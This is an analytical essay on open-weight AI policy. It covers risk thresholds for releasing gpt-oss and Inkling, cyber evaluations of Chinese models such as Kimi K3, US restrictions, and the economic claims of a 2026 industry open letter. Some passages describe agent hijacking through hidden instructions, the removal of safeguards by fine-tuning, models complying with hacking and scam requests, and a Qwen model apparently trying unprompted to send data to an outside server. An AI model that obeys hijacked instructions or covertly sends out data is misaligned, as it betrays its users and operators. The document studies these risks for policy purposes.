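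| Outside role | Three reviewers of the method, one of which also tested the model | Four organisations tested the model |
| Who judged the result | OpenAI, through its Safety Advisory Group | Thinking Machines |
| Scores for dangerous abilities | Published | Not published |

OpenAI's test was stricter because it also measured what an attacker could add through further training. For gpt-oss, this extra step mattered less than one might expect, since most of the gains in biology came from removing refusals and using a browser, and cybersecurity training added almost nothing. The same could be true of Inkling, but Thinking Machines promotes it as a model that learns quickly from fine-tuning, which makes it more important to test the effects of training it on dangerous material.

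It is also unclear exactly what would have stopped either release. OpenAI would presumably have kept the gpt-oss weights private if the fine-tuned model had reached High, but it says only that the results "contributed" to its decision. Its researchers write that safe releases will probably need new methods if small open models reach High. A large advance over other open models would also have counted against publication, though OpenAI did not say how large.

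Thinking Machines' threshold was a material addition to the risk, but the company has not defined "material". The main open questions it lists are what evidence justifies the next stage, how to treat uncertainty, what should pause a release, and how to measure whether defenders are ready. Until it publishes the more detailed framework it has promised, outsiders cannot predict how the policy would treat a more powerful model, and the company could defend almost any choice as consistent with the policy.

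### Does the bar rise with every release?

A threshold based on comparison with existing open models loosens each time someone publishes a stronger one, which is the OECD's "boiling frog" objection. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, a 975B parameter model*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave gpt-oss-120b 24 points on its index of general ability and Inkling 41, and the best Chinese open models scored higher still. The index does not measure danger, but both models passed a comparison with the open models of their time, and those had changed greatly between August 2025 and July 2026.

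The least careful developer can therefore set the baseline for everyone else. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 made it easier for OpenAI to conclude that gpt-oss added little, regardless of what safety testing their developers had done. Developers can also use earlier releases to build later ones. Thinking Machines used data from Kimi K2.5 and other open models in an early stage of Inkling's fine-tuning, though that stage took only a small fraction of the computing power.

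The usual reply is the marginal-risk argument that withholding a model protects nobody if people can already download an equally dangerous one. This is sound for a company deciding about one model, unless the new model is easier to run or adapt than the old one, but it does not limit the total risk.

A fixed limit such as OpenAI's High level doesn't change when a rival publishes a model. Such a limit matters most for the leading developer, because withholding a model prevents little harm once an equally capable one is public. Comparing a new model with those already released is therefore a reasonable rule for a company that trails the leading open models, as Thinking Machines did in July 2026, but a poor one for a company about to overtake them. Thinking Machines accepts that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

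Fixed limits are weaker when the same company sets and interprets them. OpenAI can revise its framework, and its undisclosed criteria would make an unannounced change hard to detect. METR suggested that developers share concrete thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before testing begins. Developers could then still update their tests, but would find it harder to change the limits after seeing the results.

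### What later evidence adds

Two months after the release, METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six recommendations METR considered most urgent. The machine-learning conference ICLR later accepted *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* for its 2026 meeting. Both are evidence that the method was sound, but neither involved repeating the experiment on the released weights.

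The progress of other open models gives some indirect support to OpenAI's decision. By July 2026 an attacker could download several models that were generally much more capable than gpt-oss, so withholding it would have caused a limited delay at most. This doesn't show that OpenAI measured the added risk correctly in August 2025, when fewer alternatives existed.

Because the weights are public, any group with enough computing power can fine-tune gpt-oss or Inkling with newer methods and compare the results with the developers' claims. If someone brought gpt-oss to High with the budget OpenAI assumed, the company's central finding would be wrong. For Inkling, the most informative test would add specialist training, because Thinking Machines reported only on versions with their refusals removed. A lack of known attacks would be weaker evidence for either decision, since developers have no record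 of what people do with a model on their own machines.

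## Kimi K3 and the question of restricting Chinese open models

OpenAI and Thinking Machines compared their models with open ones that Chinese developers had already published. On 16 July 2026, a day after Inkling appeared, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced a much larger model, Kimi K3. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the world's largest open-source model by that count, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. American officials had no say in the release, so they argued about whether to stop American companies from using the model.

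### Who can run a model this large

Few people can run Kimi K3, although anyone with enough disk space can download it. According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, the model activates only 104 billion of its parameters at a time, but all 2.8 trillion must stay in memory because the next piece of text may need different ones. Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory. At the same compression, Kimi K3 would need about 1.7 terabytes, enough to fill 22 of the accelerators (specialised AI chips) that can each run gpt-oss-120b alone. The recommended minimum is 64 accelerators.

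Commey allows for this by separating the date on which a group can download the weights from the date on which it can use them. If group $i$ needs $\ell_i$ years to get the model working, the capability that a release has added after $t$ years is

$$\Delta C_i(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t < \ell_i \\ q_i e^{-\lambda_i t} & \text{if } t \ge \ell_i \end{cases}$$

As before, $q_i$ is the model's usefulness to the group and $\lambda_i$ is the rate at which its members would otherwise find a substitute. Suppose a state-backed attacker needs one month to set up Kimi K3 and a hospital's security team needs a year. At Commey's baseline $\lambda_i$ for sophisticated attackers, the release has given the attacker 62% of the model's usefulness after six months and the hospital nothing. The argument that withholding a model mainly delays defenders is therefore weaker for Kimi K3 than for a model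 that runs on one chip.

The hospital can shorten its wait by renting the model from a hosting company. It then gives up some privacy, and the host has much the same control over it as the provider of a closed model. A government can also regulate a host more easily than a download. But size may not remain an obstacle. In November Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says the model matches others with two to three trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

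Moonshot wrote its own licence for Kimi K3. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, notes that new licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A licence with that requirement meets neither the Open Source AI Definition nor the licence test in the EU's AI Act.

### How far open models trail on cyberattacks

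The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how many months open models trail closed ones, a delay that NTIA called the policymaking runway. It finds the closed model whose score an open model matches and counts the months between their releases. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, puts the gap at four to seven months. AISI's earlier internal tests, on open models released between January and September 2025, had found a gap of six to ten months.

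The institute used a set of 70 short tasks and a cyber range, a simulated network that the model must attack from start to finish. The short tasks ranged from some that a data analyst could solve to others that usually require a specialist with ten years' experience. The table gives costs per short task and per run of 100 million tokens on the cyber range.

| Open model and test | Closed model with a similar score | Gap | Cost, open against closed |
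|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $6.12 against $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2, range | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | $46 against $85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 against $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, range | None; it scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months | $1.19 against $85 |

The last row falls outside UK AISI's headline estimate of four to seven months, so that estimate describes GLM-5.2 better than open models in general. The institute considers the cyber range results weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges, and because a model may stall from poor long-term planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The costs are based on developers' advertised prices, although the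 institute ran the open models on other companies' servers. The per-task figures cover only tasks that both models solved every time, which leaves out the hardest ones.

This lag was measured on past models and may not hold for newer ones. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen, and the institute warned that its results could not predict whether open models would repeat them. If the same lag held, an open model would match those two between August and November.

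According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American AI developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) about as well as Mythos Preview. The committee's summary does not name the developer, and an American AI company has a commercial interest in alarming findings about a Chinese rival. But the five-month interval is consistent with the July estimate.

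Kimi K3 was further behind. AISI tested it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that evaluates AI models, and they published preliminary results four days before Moonshot released the weights. They asked each model to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% (CAISI, 2026), while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

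On the cyber range's 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The range had no defenders and did not penalise models for setting off alarms. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once someone gave it access and told it to.

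Moonshot then closed much of the gap in under four months. On 5 November it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 81 on the company's internal cybersecurity benchmark, up from 33 for its predecessor. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that Moonshot had removed dangerous cyber data from the training set, which lowered the model's ability by 9.5 percentage points. The company concluded that better general coding data had made the model better at hacking anyway, and this gain was much larger than the reduction from filtering.

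The gap in general ability has been wider. In late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index and the leading public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, which suggests that the overall lag could grow to nine months. A policy based on this overall lag would overestimate the time available to prepare for cyberattacks.

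### Whether users can trust a Chinese model

These results concern what attackers could do with an open model from any country. Critics of Chinese models also argue, for four main reasons, that companies put themselves at risk by using them. The usual reply is that a model running on the user's own computers sends nothing to China, but this addresses some of those reasons much better than others.

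China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so anyone who sends data to a service in China has to assume that officials could obtain it. This is much less of a concern for a copy of Kimi K3 running on a server in Ohio, because Moonshot holds no data from it.

It does not work for censorship, which is part of what the model learned. In November 2025 CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in several languages and found it heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. This would hardly affect an American company that uses the model to write code, but it would matter to a publisher or school that serves Chinese speakers. Such users could try to train the censorship out, but they would first need to know which subjects it affects.

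**Weaker resistance to misuse.** CAISI's first large study compared three DeepSeek models with leading American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reports that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, including hijacking webcams and running romance frauds, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Kimi K3's safeguards also failed to stop it from attempting attacks in the joint test.

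CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models and would help develop exploits, but that it seemed harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its safeguards) than other Chinese open models.

Running the model privately does not address misuse, because the danger comes from other people who also run it privately. A better reply to the misuse concern is that refusals protect little in any open model, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss showed. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Weak refusals matter mainly for casual misusers who would not take that trouble.

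The committee also cites public reports that an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The reported attacks are a serious reason to improve defences and to be cautious about publishing weights, but they make a weak case for restricting American companies, because the attacker would have ignored the rule.

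A company may worry that a model will write flawed code, or act against its user when it meets a hidden trigger. CAISI's work on agent hijacking comes closest to testing for this. In agent hijacking, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to hijacking than other Chinese open models.

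The House committees say that a Chinese model's security properties can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls this part of their report "a bit handwavy" and points out that any AI system may have flaws that tests do not find. He is right, and the committees' argument therefore applies to models from any country. It would be stronger with evidence that Chinese models contain hidden flaws more often than other models do.

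DoorDash, the food-delivery company, told the committees that it manages the risk by treating everything the model produces or proposes to do as untrusted, accepting only secure file formats, and checking the files against cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that change if anyone alters a file. The hashes can show that nobody tampered with the model after its release, but not what the developer trained into it. Treating output as untrusted is more useful because it works whatever the cause of the bad behaviour.

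The standard reply is strongest on data flows, but an experiment in autumn 2026 complicated it. Cohere Labs, an AI research group, ran Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next offline and found that in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks, the model tried to upload a short line of text to an Alibaba server that the group traced to Beijing. The model also tried, unprompted, to fetch files from an Alibaba server in Singapore.

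Other security companies reproduced the behaviour. Zenity Labs found no clear trigger, which a deliberate backdoor would normally have, and suspected an accident in training. Vals AI noted that many of the Singapore requests contained details the model had made up. According to Colville, none of the companies ruled out a backdoor, but each thought an accident more likely.

The rate is low, but a company that runs a million tasks a day could see up to ten attempts daily. Model weights can open a connection only through the software that runs them, and an administrator can block that software from reaching outside addresses. So a locally run model sends no data abroad if its operator blocks outgoing traffic. A company that gives an agent unrestricted internet access does not have that guarantee, whichever country the model comes from.

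### What Beijing wants from open models

China's government supports open models. The State Council, its cabinet, has directed the country to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have described the aim as combining cheap exports with ties that are hard to break, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The committee also says state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help Chinese developers bear heavy losses.

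Officials present the same policy abroad as cooperation. The World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, which China's internet regulator co-hosts, made open source its theme in November 2026. Premier Li Qiang said there that open source would help countries share the benefits of AI, and ministers from 20 countries, including Kazakhstan, South Africa, Iran and Zambia, agreed to cooperate more closely on it.

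China regulates generative AI services more strictly than model weights. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must keep its output in line with "core socialist values". If the service could sway public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures do not cover a developer that builds a model without offering it to the Chinese public. A company that both releases weights and offers a service in China has good reason to train one set of weights that satisfies the domestic rules, which would help explain why the model that users download abroad is censored, mostly in Chinese.

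A few signs in 2026 suggested that China might limit what its developers publish. The House committees cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. At Wuzhen, a DeepSeek researcher acknowledged that open source could amplify safety problems and said the company was exploring limits on some capabilities. Neither is a rule, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro the same week.

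A limit of that kind would partly support the committees' warning about dependence. American companies could keep the copies they had but would get no newer versions. Those that rely on regular upgrades would be more exposed than those whose current model is good enough.

### What Washington considered and decided

The Commerce Department drafted rules on Chinese open models as early as the summer of 2025, long before Kimi K3, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them, according to Axios reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. Kimi K3 and staff changes at the White House revived the idea. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, which Moonshot denies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same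 day.

Axios and the New York Times, whose account appears in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, together described a range of options. From mildest to most severe, they were roughly:

- security warnings about Chinese models
- limits on which models federal agencies may use
- security requirements and legal liability for American companies that host Chinese models
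- sanctions on the developers, or a place on a trade blacklist
- a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them

The severe options would be hard to apply because anyone who has downloaded a model can rename it, alter it and build it into another product. The coding tool Cursor, for example, has its own model, built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A ban on company use would therefore have to specify when an altered Chinese model no longer counts as Chinese. The European Commission used a compute threshold to settle a similar question, who becomes responsible for a modified model, but a compute threshold would be of little use for finding hidden behaviour.

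A rule for hosts would be easier to enforce, and it would affect most users of a model as large as Kimi K3. According to The Decoder, OpenAI strategist Dean Ball predicted a softer approach, in which officials would create enough regulatory risk to make regulated companies back away from Chinese models. He thought officials would probably not go so far that the big cloud firms stopped hosting the models, because start-ups would then turn to "sketchier providers".

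Commercial interests were prominent on both sides. According to the New York Times, OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that the two companies would lock in their lead. OpenAI told the newspaper that open and closed models both have a role, and Anthropic declined to comment. The administration backed off the bans and turned to making American models more competitive.

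By mid-October, the US government had not blacklisted any Chinese developer over distillation (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Z.ai was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies but does not stop Americans from downloading what they publish. Hugging Face used a Z.ai model that summer to investigate an attack on its systems.

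The government did restrict its own use through a Department of Homeland Security order, made public in October, that excluded DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems. On 20 November the two House committees made 12 recommendations, which Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* summarises. They would extend the exclusion to all Chinese-developed models in federal systems and contract work, remove such models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop agencies' cybersecurity grants from paying for them. The recommendations are not binding and would leave most private companies free to use the models.

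Some companies may stop using Chinese models even without a law. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing them out because of "geopolitical risk". SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, develops its own models, so Cursor may also have other reasons to switch.

There is a reasonable case for limiting Chinese models on government systems, because federal agencies handle sensitive data and can choose another model at modest cost. A limit based on nationality is a crude substitute for testing, since it treats GLM-5.2 and the weakest DeepSeek model alike and ignores how an agency would run either one. But it is quick to apply, and officials can check compliance for products whose suppliers disclose which model they use.

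The strongest US measure in 2026 applied to chips. A Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November requires American suppliers to get permission before selling advanced chips to data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security".

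The rule does not affect anyone who already has Kimi K3, but it may delay later versions. Moonshot rents most of its training capacity and prefers overseas providers. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that the next major version, Kimi K4, could slip to mid-2027, and that the usual six months between major releases could become a year or more if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), guidance issued on 1 December gives some data centres that already serve Chinese companies until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, and the Commerce Department will decide each request separately.

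## What the open letter of July 2026 claims about adoption, growth, jobs and trust

While officials in Washington debated restrictions on Chinese models, American technology companies publicly argued for open weights. On 24 July 2026, eight days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, 25 companies and organisations published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They told policymakers that downloadable models spread AI through the economy, strengthen competition and can make the technology safer. They cited no studies, but researchers have measured some of the effects they claimed.

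### Who signed the letter

The letter does not name an author. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with shepherding it, while Fortune (2026) described Nvidia and Microsoft as leading the coalition. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first ever post on X. The 25 original signatories make their money in different ways:

| Business | First signatories | What they gain from more open models |
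|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and cloud services | Dell, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia | Demand for hardware and hosting |
| Developing open-weight models | Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Meta, Mistral, Reflection | Freedom to keep publishing |
| Products and services that use AI | Box, CrowdStrike, Mariana Minerals, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow, Telnyx | Cheaper models and a choice of suppliers |
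| Hosting or comparing models | Arena, Hugging Face | More models and more visitors |
| Funding or speaking for start-ups | American Innovators Network, Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator | Lower costs for the start-ups they support |
| Open-source software groups | Linux Foundation, Mozilla | Support for the kind of development they promote |

Some of them belong in more than one row, since IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia also publish open models.

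The list had 35 names on 25 July, according to Arkolith's *Open-Weight AI Letter Turns Policy Into a Cost Fight*, and Willison put it at 235 on 2 August. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the company's own page for the letter, gives the last dated count, more than 270 on 3 August. Microsoft has since stopped adding names.

On the day the letter launched, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that the three biggest absentees, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sold closed models and would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed within three days, while Anthropic published its own position instead.

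How a company makes money helps predict its view of open weights, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes, but it does not explain every signatory. OpenAI and Google sell mostly closed models, but they also publish smaller open ones, and a company can give away a model and still earn money from the services around it. Signing also required little, because the letter does not commit anyone to publish anything.

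### What the signatories asked for

They asked the government to:

- give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power
- invest in shared datasets, tools and methods of evaluation
- avoid "premature restrictions" on open models
- deal with the unlawful copying of closed models through targeted rules, without restricting distillation in general

The signatories did not define "premature", propose a capability threshold, or say what evidence would justify a restriction, so a reader cannot tell whether any particular rule would satisfy them.

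The letter also never mentions China, although it was timed in response to proposed restrictions on Chinese models. Two days earlier, more than 200 start-ups had written to the administration to oppose an outright ban, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, told Fortune that a ban would set an awful precedent. The omission made it easier for companies with different views of Chinese models to sign. OpenAI, which the New York Times said had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, could support open weights in general without abandoning that position.

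Willison found only one surprise in the letter, the passage on distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic had accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect some 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, notes that nobody has adjudicated these claims. The signatories reasonably distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful extraction, because many developers train small models on the outputs of their own larger ones. But both use the same technique, and the difference is whether the owner of the larger model agreed.

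### Adoption

The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced models without training their own or paying a leading developer's prices for every task. Anyone can confirm that this option exists, but it is harder to find out how many organisations use it.

Supporters often cite download counts. Hugging Face hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models, and in July 2025 five of its ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, according to Özcan and colleagues. Download counts can overstate how many people depend on a model, because automated software may fetch the same model every time it rebuilds a test system, and a researcher may try ten models and keep one. They can also miss heavy use, because a hosting company needs only one copy to serve thousands of customers.

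A better measure is the number of tokens, the units of text that models read and write. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many models, counts them. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) used usage data from May to September 2025 and found that closed models handled 80% of OpenRouter's tokens on average and earned more than 95% of the revenue. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, found that the balance had changed a great deal by July 2026. The table gives his estimates in trillions of tokens a week. Its third column counts only the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

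| Week beginning | All models | Closed models from the four US labs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Use of the four labs' closed models grew 39-fold in 18 months, while use of all other models grew more than 200-fold. Those other models include closed ones from other companies, so open-weight models had at most 77% of the traffic in the last row. The week in that row ended a day before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, so only Moonshot could serve K3 at the time.

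OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market when Nagle and Yue studied it. Its customers are mostly developers who can change models easily. Its figures leave out ChatGPT subscriptions and requests sent directly to OpenAI, which would raise the share of closed models, and they also leave out models that people run on their own machines. The shift is good evidence that developers move to open models when switching is easy, but much weaker evidence about the factories, hospitals and farms that the signatories mention.

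A majority of tokens is also not a majority of spending. If closed models handle a share $s$ of tokens and cost $p$ times as much as open ones, their share of revenue is

$$r = \frac{sp}{sp + (1 - s)}.$$

Nagle and Yue found that closed models cost about six times as much as open ones. With $s = 0.80$ and $p = 6$, the formula gives 96%, in line with the revenue share they observed. If the price gap had stayed the same until July 2026, the four labs would still have earned about 64% of the revenue with 23% of the tokens.

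The evidence on price is strong. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud and found open models 90% cheaper than closed ones of the same measured intelligence. Open models are cheaper because any hosting company can offer them, so competition pushes their price towards the cost of the computing.

Open weights do not guarantee a low price, though. Taboga reports that Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, compared with $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $4.40 for the open GLM-5.2. K3 also generated about twice as many tokens as a typical model on the tests in Artificial Analysis's index. Running all the tests cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $640 with xAI's Grok 4.5. These are prices from K3's launch, before other companies could host it and compete with Moonshot.

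Buyers do not choose on price alone. *State of AI* (2026) found little relationship between price and usage on OpenRouter. Nagle and Yue suggest that customers may stay with closed models because of switching costs, trust in a brand or reluctance to use foreign models, but they could not tell which mattered most. Large enough savings can outweigh these reasons. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

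The signatories are right that most of the internet depends on open-source software, which has a much longer record of adoption than open-weight models. But a company can run Linux on a computer it already owns, while a large open-weight model needs accelerators and people who can run and monitor it. Taboga therefore expects only a small, though important, group of AI buyers to turn published weights into a working service. Even Moonshot ran short of capacity after announcing Kimi K3 and had to pause new subscriptions.

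American developers are not leading the growth of open models. Chinese models accounted for 50–60% of new open-model adoption and American ones for 25–30%, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026). The signatories could reply that the government should therefore invest in American models, but the figures support that reply only if American developers would use the money to publish models that people prefer.

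### Growth

The signatories promise prosperity without putting a number on it. Nagle and Yue offer one: they estimate that users could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by choosing open models more often. They reached it in three steps:

1. Find closed models on OpenRouter for which an open model scored higher and cost less.
2. Assume that the users of each such closed model switch to the open one, and add up the savings.
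3. Apply the same proportion to the whole market.

The second step gave savings of $104 million to $146 million on OpenRouter, equal to 57–80% of its revenue. For the third, Nagle and Yue tried three estimates of the whole market, ranging from $35.1 billion to $60.4 billion, and got savings of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. Their preferred figure uses the smallest market estimate and a saving of about 71%.

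The extrapolation is the weakest step, since it starts from less than 1% of the market. The estimate also assumes that a benchmark measures what customers want. A bank, for example, might pay more for a closed model because the supplier accepts legal liability, which the benchmark doesn't measure and the bank would lose by switching. Nagle and Yue acknowledge this and treat the $24.8 billion as a measure of how much such factors matter.

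Much of this saving would be a transfer to customers from the companies that sell closed models, although MIT Sloan's summary of the research calls it a saving for "the global AI economy". The economy would grow only if customers used AI for work they could not previously afford, or spent the money more productively than the sellers would have.

Nagle and Yue also ran the calculation in reverse and estimated that users of open models would lose between $350 million and $1.23 billion if they had to switch to closed ones. This is a better guide to what open models were already contributing through direct use in 2025 than the more widely repeated figure, which is more than twenty times as large. Their estimate leaves out fine-tuning and the knowledge that others gain from published models, neither of which anyone has yet measured. Nagle and Yue think these could be worth more than the savings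 they measured.

Supporters also have an interest in the research, since Nagle works at MIT and at the Linux Foundation, which signed the letter. That does not invalidate the paper, which states its limits clearly, but independent researchers should repeat the estimate with data from 2026, when open models were handling a much larger share of requests.

Nagle and two colleagues found that countries whose programmers contribute more to open-source software also see more new companies, according to an article on the website of PyTorch, a machine-learning software project. They also found that companies that contribute tend to grow faster. These are correlations, and a thriving technology sector could cause both the contributions and the business growth.

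In any case, the finding may not apply to open-weight models, because it concerns people who contribute to shared software and learn from one another. Thousands of programmers can improve Linux, and their changes go into the next version. Outsiders can fine-tune Kimi K3 and publish the result, but Moonshot alone decides what goes into Kimi K4. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy. They could point only to parallel trends, such as the number of open generative AI projects on GitHub, which nearly doubled in 2024 to almost 150,000.

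The signatories also claim that competition from open models will keep the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". Taboga tested part of this claim using share prices. Nvidia's shares fell 17% when DeepSeek's R1 alarmed investors in January 2025. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Nvidia fell 4.6%, while Moonshot's Chinese rivals Zhipu and MiniMax fell 35.1% and 17.1%. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop AI models, lost less than 2%.

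Taboga warns that other news, including company earnings and renewed conflict between the United States and Iran, affected prices in the same days, but his interpretation is still plausible. An open model competes most directly with companies that sell little besides a similar model, while a company with customers, data centres and other products can use the new model or sell the computing to run it. On that view, open weights move profits from one part of the industry to another. Some of those profits will reach small firms as lower prices, but the owners of chips and cloud services are well placed to keep the rest, and several of them signed the letter.

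Cheaper models have not reduced demand for chips so far. Nvidia's revenue was $82 billion in the three months to April 2026, up from $44 billion a year earlier. Taboga sees this as an example of the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource in total when it becomes cheaper to use. That explanation is consistent with Nvidia's interest in open models, but closed models also needed many more chips over that year, so the revenue figures do not show how much open models contributed.

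### Jobs

The signatories say nothing directly about employment, though they promise "opportunities" and describe AI spreading to farms, classrooms and main-street businesses. A case for open weights based on jobs needs another source, such as *The Economic and Workforce Impacts of Open Source AI*, a 2025 report by the Linux Foundation's research arm.

*Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (Nagle, 2025) states that Meta commissioned the report. The researchers gathered existing evidence from companies, universities and open-source projects, so the report can be no stronger than the studies it draws on. Meta and the report's publisher later signed the letter.

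The PyTorch article makes the same economic case, but its evidence is only indirectly linked to jobs. It cites a finding that two-thirds of organisations say open-source AI is cheaper to deploy. This is evidence of what managers believe, but a cheaper tool may lead a company to hire more people, fewer or the same number. The article also cites studies in which AI cut a business unit's costs by more than half. Those savings come from AI in general, not open models specifically, and they would count against the jobs claim if a company achieved them by employing fewer people.

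The link between open-source software and new companies is more promising, since start-ups hire people. But a similar claim about open weights would require evidence that the software contributions caused the start-ups, that published weights have the same effect, and that the new firms create more jobs than they displace elsewhere. The article doesn't establish any of this for weights.

A direct test would compare employment at firms that adopted open models with employment at similar firms that adopted closed ones. If both groups hired at the same rate, openness would make little difference to jobs, whatever the effect of AI itself. Open models could still affect employment at firms that could not otherwise afford AI, so a good study should include those firms too. Until someone runs such a study, the case for open weights should not rest on jobs.

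### Whether outsiders can inspect a model

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer cannot control weights once they are released and altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that openness may also be among the best routes to safety, since many people can examine a model, find its weaknesses and improve it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) similarly argues that anyone can scrutinise an open system, while only a company's own staff can examine the inner workings of a closed one.

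The comparison with software is helpful up to a point. A programmer who reads source code can find a fault and propose a correction that reaches everyone who installs the next update, but this only works if someone looks. In 2021 a flaw in Log4j, a small open-source library for recording what a program does, put governments and banks around the world at risk, even though its code had always been public.

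Weights are much harder to examine, because no single number among them corresponds to a mistake that a reader could correct. Outsiders can still test a model as often as they like, study its internal activity and retrain it. Cohere Labs caught Qwen3.8-Flash-Next trying to contact Alibaba's servers this way, which supports the signatories' argument. But investigators would probably have needed Alibaba's training data and records to settle whether the cause was a backdoor or an accident, and the weights contain neither.

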